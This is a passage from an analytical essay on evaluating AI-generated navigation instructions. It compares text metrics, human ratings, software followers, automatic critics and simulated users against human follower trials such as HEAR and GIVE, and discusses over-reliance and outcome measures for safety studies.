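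Both speaker models are now old, but the scores remain in use. Yang and colleagues lead with them in their 2026 study of VTInstructor. In the last stage of training, the system wrote eight candidate instructions for each route and got a reward based on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, so higher values on those four scores are weak evidence that the instructions got better for people. SPICE, which was not part of the reward, also rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.245. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training on these scores does not directly aim at getting anybody to the goal.

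Their results also allow a newer check of the scores. They fed instructions from VTInstructor and twelve general-purpose models to a navigation program called CorrectNav, and report that text scores and the program's success are positively correlated. The strength of the correlation depends heavily on the score. Across the twelve general-purpose models, the rank correlation with the program's success rate is about 0.2 for CIDEr, but about 0.9 for SPICE and METEOR. Instructions from GLM-4.6V had more than twice the CIDEr score of those from Grok 4 (0.168 against 0.073), but the program reached the goal in 29.9 per cent of attempts with GLM-4.6V's instructions and 45.5 per cent with Grok 4's. SPICE does well in both studies. METEOR does well only with the software follower, so its high correlation may reflect how CorrectNav follows instructions more than how people do.

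### Ratings

A rater receives the instruction, usually with pictures or video of the route, and gives it a numerical rating. Unlike a text score, a rating needs no reference, and a rater can notice when the instruction mentions a sofa that is not in the picture.

Followers' ratings can lead a developer to choose the instructions that get fewer people to the goal. In the 2021 trial, followers rated EnvDrop's instructions 3.83 on average and human instructions with swapped directions 3.67, but 47.7 per cent reached the goal with EnvDrop's instructions, against 58.9 per cent with the swapped directions.

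These annotators had even tried to follow the instruction before rating it. Zhao and colleagues asked them whether they thought it contained mistakes, on a scale from "way too many mistakes to follow" to no mistakes and very easy to follow. The ratings order 16 of the table's 21 pairs correctly, and four of the five errors place instructions from a program above damaged human ones that brought more people to the goal. A possible explanation, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, is that people can only report the mistakes they notice. A long, detailed instruction with "left" and "right" swapped soon contradicts what the follower sees, which lowers the rating but also gives an attentive follower a chance to recover. A short, plausible instruction may lead someone into the wrong room without contradicting anything, and a follower who believes it is the right room has no reason to mark the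 instruction down.

Errors that raters miss are worrying for safety because users are more likely to act on them. When a rater can spot an error, many users will spot it too, and they may stop or ask.

Most raters know less than these followers did. The three in the VTInstructor study saw only still frames and walked none of the routes. They rated each instruction's movements, landmarks and directions, and how easy it would be to follow. VTInstructor's lead over GPT-5.4 was much larger for directions (4.25 against 2.53) than for landmarks (4.21 against 3.55), which suggests that the raters checked the turns and did not just reward good prose. The three raters' average scores were also very close, but this shows only that they judged the instructions in the same way. All three could miss the same ambiguous doorway, because the still frames come from the correct route and show the doorway the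 camera went through.

One advantage of ratings over a success rate is that a rater can judge a danger without exposing anyone to it. An electrician who reads instructions for wiring a plug can see that the step for switching off the power comes too late. The developer needs raters who know the hazard, and needs to ask them about it directly. Asking how easy the instructions would be to follow is the wrong question, since a dangerous instruction can be very easy to follow.

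### Software followers

A software follower receives the instruction and a view of the starting point, and returns a path through the simulator. The developer can then compute success rate and navigation error, as with a human follower. Software seems to be the closest substitute for a person because it has to act on the text, so a wrong turn in the instruction can lead it off the route.

The 2021 trial also tested this substitute. The researchers trained three copies of a navigation program from different random starting points and compared their results with the human followers'. For single instructions from the two speaker models, the copies' average score correlated with human success at a τ between 0.21 and 0.27. Without ties, this would mean that the score ordered about 61 to 63 of every 100 pairs of instructions correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. For ranking whole systems, the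 interval for τ included zero (−0.33 to 0.39). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of styles among the nine systems, many of them unlike the programs' training text.

SPICE was better at ranking systems over many routes, while the software followers were better at choosing between two wordings from the same kind of source. This makes software followers useful inside an agent that generates instructions, which can write several versions and send the best one.

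Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, built such a system before they went on to HEAR. Their speaker model first samples a set C of candidate wordings for the route r. A listener model, which is a software follower inside the agent, then simulates how somebody would walk in response to each candidate. The system sends the wording whose simulated walk comes closest to the intended route. In an idealised form, with F(r | w) again standing for the probability that the program takes route r after reading wording w, the choice is

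w* = argmax F(r | w), over all w in C.

F is a stand-in for the quantity of interest, H(r | w), which is the probability that a person given instruction w would take route r. To find out which part of the process limited the speaker models, the researchers compared each model with a version that had a human-written instruction among its candidates and another in which people chose among the candidates. The models produced fairly good candidates but were poor at picking the best one. Adding a better listener model raised the success rate of human followers by 11 per cent and closed 36 per cent of the gap to human-written instructions.

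This is good evidence that a software follower can improve instructions for people, because people did the final test. If the researchers had measured the gain with the same listener model that chose the instructions, they would almost certainly have found one. The system picks the instructions that the model follows best, including wordings that only the model follows well.

Generating more candidates makes this worse. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates contain some phrase to which the program responds much better than people do, perhaps because the phrase often came before a left turn in its training data. A set of 10 candidates has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one of these, and a set of 100 has a more than 99 per cent chance. The selection rule will tend to pick them because they score highly. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé also point out that listener models learn from instructions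 written by people, but inside the agent they have to score AI-written ones, which may look quite different. They argue that training on human text alone is not enough to make a listener reliable.

A partial remedy is to use several copies of the program, because copies trained from different random starting points should share fewer quirks. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), which studied speakers and listeners that reason about each other, used ten copies of each. In the 2021 trial, the average of three copies tracked human success somewhat better than a single copy did. But copies with the same design and training data will also share weaknesses that averaging does not remove. It is safer to reserve a differently built program for the final check, and safer still to use people, as the 2023 study did.

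Yang and colleagues tested VTInstructor's instructions on CorrectNav, a follower program that played no part in VTInstructor's training and whose settings stayed fixed during the test. CorrectNav reached the goal in 63.3 per cent of attempts with VTInstructor's instructions and in 61.6 per cent with human-written ones. The researchers say that a single follower program can't establish that the generated instructions are better, and they conclude only that the two are of comparable quality for this purpose.

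Even that may be too generous if the instructions are meant for people. CorrectNav failed on 38 per cent of the human-written instructions, and it is hard to tell whether the instruction or the program caused each failure. VTInstructor also learned to write in the style of the benchmark's human instructions, and navigation programs usually train on the same material. A program may therefore follow a typical instruction in that style more easily than an unusual one that a person would understand. VTInstructor's instructions did get CorrectNav to the goal far more often than those of the general-purpose models, the best of which managed 48.6 per cent. It is still unknown whether they would guide people as well as human-written instructions do.

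### Automatic critics

Some evaluation programs score how well an instruction matches images of the route. They do not follow the instruction or compare it with a reference text.

Zhao and colleagues built what they call a compatibility model in 2021. It turns the instruction and the route into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. They trained it on matching pairs from Room-to-Room and on pairs they had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping directions in the text or reversing the route. To test it, they counted an instruction as good if at least two of its three human followers had reached the destination. Given one good and one bad instruction, the model scored the good one higher about 74 per cent of the time. This made it the best of the automatic measures for single instructions, roughly level with three software followers. The researchers could rank the measures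 because they had thousands of human attempts to compare them with.

*NavComposer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate critic, NavInstrCritic, which has three parts. A matching model measures how well an instruction fits the video of its route compared with other routes. A language model scores, from 0 to 10, how well the instruction agrees with a list of the actions, scenes and objects on the route. The third part measures how varied the wording is across many instructions. Variety is useful in training data for robots, which the NavComposer instruction generator is mainly meant to produce. It does little for a person who needs to find one room, and a consistent style might well be easier to follow.

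He and colleagues did not compare the critic's scores with the success of human followers, and some of their own results suggest that the scores can be misleading. They tried several methods for NavComposer to work out from the video which way the camera had moved. One classified 98.5 per cent of movements correctly and another only 67.3 per cent, because it too often answered "move forward". The version with the less accurate method got the higher average agreement score, 4.17 against 3.67. Its score for actions was lower, as it should be, but its higher scores for scenes and objects outweighed this. For a person following the instructions, a good description of an object would not make up for a wrong turn. The researchers chose the more accurate method anyway, since they could check the movements directly.

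The agreement score may also be partly circular. For methods that don't produce their own list of actions, scenes and objects, He and colleagues used the list from their best version of NavComposer. This implies that the critic compared each version of NavComposer with its own list. If the list and the instruction both contain "forward" where the camera turned left, the critic would count the error as agreement.

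The critic's matching and agreement scores moved in opposite directions when the setting changed. The matching score was 0.62 for simulated homes like those in its training data, but 0.23 for outdoor driving videos. The agreement score rose from 4.10 in the homes to 5.49 on the road, the highest for any of the ten video sources. He and colleagues think the low matching score reflects the matcher's limited training rather than poor instructions. They may be right, but only a test with human followers could settle it. This matters because developers are most tempted to use an automatic critic in a new kind of place, where they have no human data yet.

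### Simulated users

Text scores, ratings and software followers suit an agent that writes a single instruction. Many current agents instead converse with a user, who describes the problem, asks questions and reports what happened. To test these agents without people, developers give a second language model a goal and prompt it to play the user.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with real ones on τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A user might ask an online shop to change an order or accept a return, and the agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and the user has received all the requested information. The agent was GPT-4o throughout. The researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person completed four of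 18 tasks through a chat window.

Changing only the simulated user changed the agent's measured success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to the newer simulated user between two versions of an agent could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

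For the comparison with people, the researchers picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The average success rate with simulated users on these 18 tasks was therefore 50 per cent by design. With real users in the United States it was 45.2 per cent. The averages are close because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On those where the simulated rate was 60 per cent, the rate with people was 39.0 per cent.

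Seshadri and colleagues sum up these gaps in a calibration error,

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Because the formula uses absolute differences, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. For the American participants E was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the tasks were selected. Five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will all fail about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so some tasks in the "never" group were probably easier than they looked. Even a perfect simulated user would have seemed too pessimistic on these tasks. Selection can't easily explain the gap at 60 per cent, in the middle of the scale, where the simulated users were too optimistic.

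The error E was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), and the agent succeeded less often with the former group. The simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions.

These results concern shopping, and nobody in the study had to find a room, connect a wire or carry out any other physical step, so applying them to physical instructions is an inference. A trial of medical advice that used simulated patients is a closer case. Simulated users' habit of asking questions seems likely to matter. A simulated user who is told to go through "the door on the right" may ask which of two doors the agent means, while a person in a corridor takes the nearer one. The test would then overstate how often conversation clears up an ambiguity. A simulated user also has to be told what happened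 after each step. If the test software reports that the user tightened the screw, the test treats the screw as tight, but a real person may have tightened the wrong one and reported success in good faith. Simulated users are therefore probably a worse guide for physical tasks than for retail, although nobody has measured this in the same way.

### Where substitutes are worth using

The main argument for substitutes is that development requires so many judgements. The 11,886 attempts in the 2021 trial took about 165 hours of followers' time, based on the average times for each type of instruction. A company could easily arrange that much testing before a release. But using three human followers to score each of eight candidate instructions for Room-to-Room's 4,675 training routes would take about 112,000 walks. At 45 seconds per walk, a single pass through the training data would take 1,400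 hours.

It is reasonable to use a critic for early screening, to discard poor instructions before people spend time on them. In the set of instructions on which Zhao and colleagues tested their compatibility model, 22 per cent were bad, meaning that they would fail most of their followers. A critic about as accurate as that model might flag two-thirds of the bad instructions and one-third of the good ones. Out of 1,000 instructions, 593 would pass, of which 73, or about 12 per cent, would be bad. This nearly halves the share of bad instructions, and losing 260 good ones matters little if the agent can write more. But too many bad instructions would remain for passing the screen to justify release.

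The other good use is the regression test, in which a developer runs the same routes after every change to the agent and checks whether the score drops. Relative validity is enough for this, so the substitute's errors only have to stay about the same from one version to the next. A software follower that succeeds on only 60 per cent of good instructions can still show that an update has broken the agent's left turns. The developer has to keep the substitute fixed, because changing the simulated user can move the result by nine points. If an update changes the agent's style, for instance by lengthening instructions from 25 words to 60, the substitute's errors may change too, and a stable score is then much weaker evidence that the agent has not got worse.

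Both uses depend on a comparison with people at some point. The developer needs people to follow a random sample of the instructions that the substitute has scored, including some that it gave low scores, because otherwise its false alarms go undetected. The sample should come from the current agent and the intended kind of building or task. The developer can then check how often the substitute ranks the better of two instructions higher and, separately, whether its success rate matches the human one. Seshadri and colleagues' results are a reason to do this at each level of difficulty and for each main group of users, because an average that is off by 5 points can hide errors of more than 20.

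Calibrating scores for harm is much harder. Followers in a simulator don't get injured, so scores can't be checked against injuries, and the reference texts in Room-to-Room are route descriptions, not safety advice. A developer could ask experts to mark dangerous steps and omissions in a sample of instructions, then test whether an automatic critic finds the same ones. This would be useful for screening, but it would not show how often people get hurt when they follow the instructions that pass.

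## What a study with human followers measures

In a study with human followers, researchers can see what people do with an instruction instead of inferring it from a score or a program's behavior. But what people do also depends on what the researchers tell them, which buttons they can press, and what happens when they make a mistake. HEAR, the system that marks suspected errors in its own instructions, is a useful example because Zhao and colleagues describe their trial in enough detail for readers to check the numbers.

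### How HEAR works

HEAR starts with a weak speaker model, which made errors in about two-thirds of the instructions that the researchers inspected. HEAR leaves the text unchanged but highlights phrases that may be wrong and offers three possible corrections for each in a drop-down menu, so the follower decides whether to trust the original phrase or a correction.

Two programs do this work, both versions of Airbert, a model that learned to match text to images from captioned photographs of homes on Airbnb. The first, a detector, receives the images along the route and the instruction with one phrase marked, and estimates the probability that the phrase is a hallucination. The researchers created its training data by adding errors to human-written instructions from Room-to-Room. They swapped rooms and objects, had GPT-3.5 change directions, and inserted sentences that did not belong. This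 gave them about 165,000 pairs of correct and faulty phrases.

The second program estimates the probability that a faulty phrase needs replacing and the probability that it needs deleting. HEAR uses these to score and rank the possible corrections. The score for deletion is its probability. The score for a replacement is the probability that the phrase needs replacing, multiplied by how well the new wording fits the route. Suppose the probabilities are 70 per cent for replacement and 30 per cent for deletion. "Turn left", with a fit of 0.8, scores 0.56, deletion scores 0.3, and "go straight", with a fit of 0.2, scores 0.14. The menu would list them in that order.

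Neither program is very accurate. On the test routes, the detector had an F1 score of 66.5 out of 100, compared with 43.8 for random guessing. F1 falls with both missed errors and false alarms. The three suggested corrections included the right one 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.4 per cent for three random picks from the list of candidates.

### The trial

Zhao and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested 18 routes under five conditions, with five followers for each route in each condition. They told every follower that the instruction might be imperfect. In the two "Oracle" conditions, the researchers marked the errors themselves to see how much a better detector would help.

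| Condition | What followers saw besides the instruction | Success rate (%) | Navigation error (m) | Presses of Check button | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | Nothing | 68.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| HEAR (no suggestion) | HEAR's highlights | 75.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| HEAR | HEAR's highlights and suggestions | 77.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Oracle (no suggestion) | The researchers' highlights | 81.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
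| Oracle | The researchers' highlights and corrections | 87.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Each session had seven navigation tasks, took 19 minutes on average and paid $4.10, or about $13 an hour. Followers watched a two-minute video and then started without a practice round. No follower saw the same route twice. After each task, followers rated how easy the instruction was to follow, how confident they were that they had taken the intended path, and how demanding the task was.

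Every session included one quality-control task, and the researchers analysed only the sessions in which the follower passed it. This sensibly guards against people who click through without reading, but it probably also removed some who read carefully and still got lost, and a released agent has to serve them too. The success rates therefore describe only followers who had already shown that they could do the task.

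HEAR increased the success rate by 13 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. This is a relative increase, from 68.9 to 77.8 per cent, and the absolute gain is 8.9 percentage points. Excluding quality-control tasks, the trial had 90 attempts per condition, and every success rate in the table matches a whole number of attempts out of 90. Followers reached the goal 62 times without HEAR, 68 times with its highlights alone and 70 times with both highlights and suggestions, so the reported gain amounts to eight additional arrivals. Only the Oracle conditions differ significantly from "no communication" in success rate or navigation error, so HEAR's gain could be partly or wholly due to chance.

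The reported 29 per cent reduction in navigation error is also relative. The average follower finished 4.6 metres from the goal instead of 6.6.

### The Check button

The screen had a Check button that told followers whether they had reached the goal. Followers pressed it an average of 4.1 times per attempt with highlights and suggestions, compared with 2.9 times without them. Zhao and colleagues see this as one of HEAR's benefits. They suggest that people with no hint about where an instruction is wrong may dismiss all of it and give up, while a highlight gives them somewhere to start looking.

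This may well be right, but it means the success rate partly measures how often people try again. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the followers choose the right end point at the first attempt, and the others have a one-in-three chance on each further try. If those others try once more in the first group and up to twice more in the second, 67 per cent of the first group will arrive and 78 per cent of the second. That gap of 11 points is larger than the one HEAR produced, although both groups understood their instructions equally well and would have scored 50 per cent without the button.

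The averages in the table fit this explanation. Without highlights, followers pressed the button about 261 times in total and reached the goal 62 times, or once for every 4.2 presses. With HEAR, they pressed it about 369 times and reached the goal 70 times, or once for every 5.3 presses. If HEAR had mainly helped people guess better, they should have needed fewer presses per arrival, but they needed more. Followers with the full Oracle arrived once for every 4.1 presses and had a much higher success rate. The ratio is crude because someone who never finds the goal can still press the button many times and raise it. Zhao and colleagues did not record when followers pressed the button, so their data can't show whether HEAR improved the first guess.

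Future studies could easily check whether HEAR's gain depends on the feedback by recording where the follower is when they first press the button, and scoring that location as well as the final one. A more thorough test would give half of the followers in each condition no button. If HEAR's gain were about the same in both halves, it would not depend on the feedback.

One reply is that real destinations often provide this feedback. A visitor looking for room 214 sees the number on the door, and someone looking for the café can smell it. But routes in Room-to-Room can end at an arbitrary spot, such as four steps from the bottom of a staircase, that nobody could recognise as the destination. On this view, the button only restores information that is missing from the simulator.

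The reply works well for clearly marked destinations and people who can read the signs. It is weaker for blind users, who can find the last few steps the hardest. In a test of *StreetReaderAI* (2025), a prototype that describes street-level photographs, a blind participant said that most navigation systems "can get you to the last 5-10 feet", while this one could lead users to a door and describe it. Some participants had trouble judging whether the AI's answers were true, so asking it "Am I there?" is not a reliable substitute for reading a sign.

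Followers also can't tell from a door number that they have the wrong room until they reach the door. Trying another room takes a click or two in the simulator, but in a hospital it can mean going to another floor. The persistence that helped HEAR's followers would take real visitors into more places where they should not be. In the HEAR trial, someone who opens three wrong doors before finding the right one still counts as a success, regardless of what those rooms were.

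### Correct text, wrong highlight

HEAR can also mislead people who have a correct instruction. In one example, the instruction was to walk past a reception desk and out of the door on the right, and HEAR wrongly highlighted the part about the door. A follower who saw only the highlight still reached the goal. Another follower also saw HEAR's suggestions, the first of which was to delete the highlighted phrase, and went the other way and failed. Zhao and colleagues think that the highlight and the suggestion reinforced each other, convincing the follower that the correct phrase was wrong.

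HEAR's second program assumes that a phrase contains an error and estimates only what kind, so it cannot contradict the detector. Its suggestion was therefore not independent evidence of an error. A follower who doesn't know this may reasonably take the detection and the suggestion as two separate signs that the phrase is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a larger experiment, in which 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable with advice from an AI model. Half saw only the overall advice, and half also saw separate AI assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether the two assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people followed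 the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed. Seeing disagreement did not make them more careful. Overall, participants who saw the separate assessments overrode wrong advice in 35.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.9 per cent for the others.

HEAR's suggestions seem to have raised confidence in much the same way. Followers gave average confidence ratings of 4.1 and 4.2 in the two conditions with suggestions, and between 3.8 and 3.9 in the other three. The HEAR group was the most confident, although both Oracle groups reached the goal more often. This is a safety concern because followers who feel confident in the wrong corridor have less reason to stop.

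It is unclear how many followers HEAR misled. Suggestions added a net two arrivals, which could mean that they helped two followers and hurt none, or helped twelve and hurt ten. The difference matters a lot for a safety decision, because in the second case ten followers would have been better off with the plain text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace results to particular highlights, because they scored only the end point.

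### Familiar buildings

The 18 routes were new, but the speaker model and HEAR's two programs had an advantage because they had all been trained on other routes through the same buildings. In the 2021 trial, success with two older speaker models was 5 to 7 points lower in unfamiliar buildings, so HEAR's 77.8 per cent would probably be lower in a new building.

The effect on the gain of 8.9 points is harder to predict. In a new building the speaker model would probably make more errors, which would leave HEAR more to correct. But the detector, which would not have been trained on that building either, might highlight more of the wrong phrases. A developer who wants to use HEAR in an airport would have to repeat the comparison there, or at least on scans of buildings that were not used to train any of the programs.

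### Over-reliance, pay and being watched

Over-reliance on an AI system means acting on its output when that output is wrong, or leaving it a decision it should not make. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Someone may distrust an agent and follow it anyway because they are late. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do when the agent is wrong, not just give them a questionnaire about trust. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that over-reliance is difficult to measure when people use some parts of a long answer and ignore others. It is easier to measure with route instructions, because most junctions have a correct exit and the follower either takes it or doesn't.

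Recent experiments suggest that over-reliance is common, at least for questions on a screen. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when its answers were wrong. People who consulted the assistant followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

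Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people questions about visual details in films that an AI model usually gets wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to the model's advice cut accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent and raised confidence from 30 to 76 per cent. The share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 per cent.

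Walkers may not follow a wrong turn as often as four times in five. They can often see that an instruction is wrong, for instance when it mentions a staircase and there isn't one, whereas a puzzle gives little sign that the assistant's answer is wrong. In the HEAR trial, 69 per cent of followers without highlights reached the goal, although most of their instructions probably contained an error. In the 2021 trial, 59 per cent reached it even after the researchers had swapped "left" and "right". So people notice many errors and work around them. The screen experiments may be a fair guide only to plausible errors, which nothing in the surroundings contradicts.

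People also reject more wrong advice when they are paid for correct answers and get immediate feedback. Shaw and Nave gave both to half of the 450 participants in their third experiment, with a bonus of 20 cents for correct answers. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. In the film study, payment for accuracy raised the share of correct answers only from 9 to 16 per cent. The tasks are different, but this hints that the feedback may have caused much of the increase in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

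HEAR's followers also had feedback, from the Check button, and other reasons to be sceptical. The researchers had told them that the instruction might be wrong, and the introduction to the University of Maryland's demo version of the task says that it helps to improve an AI system, which invites people to look for faults. They also knew that the researchers were recording them. Users of a navigation app mostly get none of this and have chosen to use the app, so they may trust it more. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

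In other ways, HEAR's followers had less reason to be careful than a real user, such as someone about to miss an appointment. They earned a flat fee, and a wrong turn had no consequences for them. But wanting to avoid harm only helps a real user who notices the danger. On balance, the HEAR trial probably understates how often people would follow a plausible wrong instruction without question, though nobody has tested this by running the same routes with and without the warning and the feedback.

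### Outcomes for a safety study

A safety study would have to record what happens between the start and the end point. The table defines six outcomes so that two people watching the same recordings should get nearly the same counts.

| Outcome | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a hazardous area | Each time a follower crosses the boundary of a zone that a safety expert marked on the floor plan before the trial | Attempts |
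| Near miss | Each event on a list fixed in advance, such as a stumble or a driver braking for the follower, if it results from the instruction | Attempts |
| Time on a wrong path | Seconds between leaving the intended route and returning to it, or until the attempt ends | Total walking time |
| Recovery | Departures from the route after which the follower gets back to it without help within a set time | All departures |
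| Obeying a wrong instruction | Planted errors that the follower acts on | Planted errors that the follower reaches |
| Stopping to ask | Junctions at which the follower stops and asks a person or the agent before going on | Junctions reached, separately for right and wrong instructions |

Researchers need to list the hazardous zones before the trial. Otherwise they might decide afterwards that a loading bay was harmless because nobody got hurt there. It also helps to record whether a follower entered a zone by following the instruction or by straying from it, because the first calls for a different route and the second for clearer wording.

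Recording near misses requires video or an observer, and some judgement about the cause. Two coders who don't know which agent the follower used should make that judgement independently. If an observer has to grab a follower's arm at the top of a staircase, that must count as a near miss, because otherwise an agent would look safer when its observers were more attentive.

Measuring time on a wrong path requires a rule for when somebody has left the route. *Navig-AI-tion* (Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) used a distance of 10 metres from the route in an outdoor trial with 12 people, who walked three routes of about 600 metres each. Every participant tried Google Maps' spoken directions, AI-written directions based on landmarks, and the AI-written directions with an added sound that came from the direction of the next turn. Ten metres works in a park, but indoors it would miss a follower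 in the wrong room next door, so it is better there to count a departure when the follower leaves a junction by an exit that isn't on the route.

In that trial an experimenter walked closely behind the participants and told them whenever they went the wrong way. This kept them safe, but it had the same effect as a Check button. Lystbæk and colleagues could count departures from the route, but they could not measure how long people would have stayed lost or whether they would have recovered. At a dead end on one route, participants went wrong eight times with AI-written directions alone, three times with Google Maps and never with the added sound. Most participants still preferred the AI-written directions to Google Maps, so a study that asked only for preferences would have missed the problem. The AI model also sometimes confused left and right, although the researchers had designed the prompt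 to prevent this.

The time limit for recovery should depend on the hazard. *HoloAssist* (2023), a collection of recordings in which instructors guide people through physical tasks, offers a rough standard. Instructors interrupted critical mistakes in less than five seconds, but left others for the person to notice or corrected them later. A follower who wanders into the wrong corridor could have two minutes to get back, while one who walks towards a moving vehicle has a few seconds. HEAR may prove most useful for recovery. One of its users said the highlights made it easier to know where to go back to, but a score based on the end point can't show how many others used them this way.

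Researchers measure whether people follow wrong instructions by planting errors, because natural errors may be too rare or too hard to compare. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which an AI assistant that could give misinformation helped people rank items by their value for surviving in a desert or on the moon. In a building, planted errors should lead people only to safe places, such as an empty room with a "no entry" sign on the door.

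The rate at which people obey wrong instructions means little by itself, since someone who ignores the agent completely would have a perfect score. Researchers also need the rate at which people follow correct ones. The difference,

D = P(follow | right) − P(follow | wrong),

measures how well people tell the two apart. It is 1 if they follow every right instruction and no wrong one, and 0 if they follow both equally often. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment D was 0.13 (0.927 − 0.798). In the used-car experiment it was 0.12 for people who saw only the overall advice and 0.11 for those who also saw the separate assessments, which made people follow advice more without helping them to judge it.

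Teaching people to distrust an agent can also cause mistakes. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced good advice with a mistake. A navigation agent that is right more often than their AI model would make this trade-off worse. A warning on every instruction could therefore cause more people to get lost than it helps, while one that appears mainly on faulty phrases should raise D. HEAR tries to do the latter, and a test with planted errors would show whether it succeeds.

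Asking for help is usually the safest response to an unclear instruction, but researchers tend to penalize it. *I2EDL* (2024) presents a navigation program that can ask a person about suspected errors in the instruction, and introduces a measure that weights success by the number of these interactions. That makes sense for a robot that would otherwise interrupt its owner too often. But for a person in a hospital corridor, asking at a junction where the instruction is wrong may prevent a harm event, while an unnecessary question takes half a minute. Counting these two kinds of question separately would keep an agent from scoring better just because its users are too confident to ask.

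Some of this can be studied without a new trial because Zhao and colleagues recorded every follower's path. Researchers could mark the staircases in those buildings and count how often people in each condition took one that was off the route. The counts would be small, and people click through a simulated staircase more casually than they would walk down a real one. Still, the counts would give a first indication of whether the extra searching that HEAR encourages takes people into places where they could fall.

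## Who the annotators are, and whom they stand for

HEAR's followers were paid online workers who had passed a quality-control route. Hospital visitors are not screened this way, and some read little English or cannot see. Anyone who releases an agent based on a trial like HEAR's assumes that these visitors would do roughly what the paid followers did.

### The same systems on the web and in a laboratory

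GIVE, a contest begun in 2008 for systems that generate instructions, allows a direct check of this assumption because its organisers ran the same test with two very different groups of people. Players search a virtual building for a trophy hidden in a wall safe behind a picture. To open the safe, they must press several buttons in the right order. They lose if they set off an alarm, for instance by stepping on the wrong floor tile. The system being tested knows the building and the solution, and sends the player written instructions during the game.

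*Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, by Byron, Koller and colleagues, describes the web version (NLG is natural language generation). Players from 48 countries, recruited through press releases and science blogs, completed 1,143 valid games over three months. Four universities supplied five systems. One, Warm-Cold, only told players whether they were getting closer to their next target. The organisers included it to see whether the test would detect an obviously bad system.

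Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues (2009), in *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems*, repeated the test in a laboratory with 91 people from a college campus. They used only the easiest of the three virtual buildings. Everyone played with all five systems, but the comparison uses only each person's first game, which leaves about 18 games per system. The success rates below are for that building and exclude abandoned games.

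| System | Success on the web (%) | Success in the laboratory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 91 | 100 |
| Union | 93 | 100 |
| Madrid | 76 | 95 |
| Twente | 85 | 93 |
| Warm-Cold | 24 | 17 |

Koller and colleagues compared every pair of systems on 17 measures, including success, completion time and ratings, making 170 comparisons. Twenty-six differences were significant only in the web test, and six only in the laboratory. Where a difference was significant in both, the two systems ranked in the same order each time.

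This supports the relative validity of web samples, but only weakly for success rates. In the laboratory, the only significant differences in success were between Warm-Cold and the other four systems. Both groups succeeded less often with "warmer" and "colder" than with directions, as expected. The laboratory sample was too small to separate the other four systems, and Madrid and Twente ranked in opposite order in the two groups.

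The choice of building affected the ranking more than the choice of people did. On the web, Austin beat Madrid in the easiest building, but over all three buildings Madrid's players succeeded in 71 per cent of games and Austin's in 40 per cent. (These figures probably count abandoned games as failures, so they are not comparable with the table.) Madrid's success rate was about the same in all three buildings, while Austin's varied widely. The laboratory experiment did not include the two harder buildings, so it could not test this reversal.

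Absolute success rates differed by up to 19 points between the laboratory and the web, and Koller and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the two groups of players. In the laboratory, 93 per cent of participants rated their English as "expert" or better, compared with 62 per cent on the web. Among web players with good English, every system except Warm-Cold had a success rate of at least 86 per cent. For Madrid, counting only these web players narrows the 19-point gap by at least 10 points.

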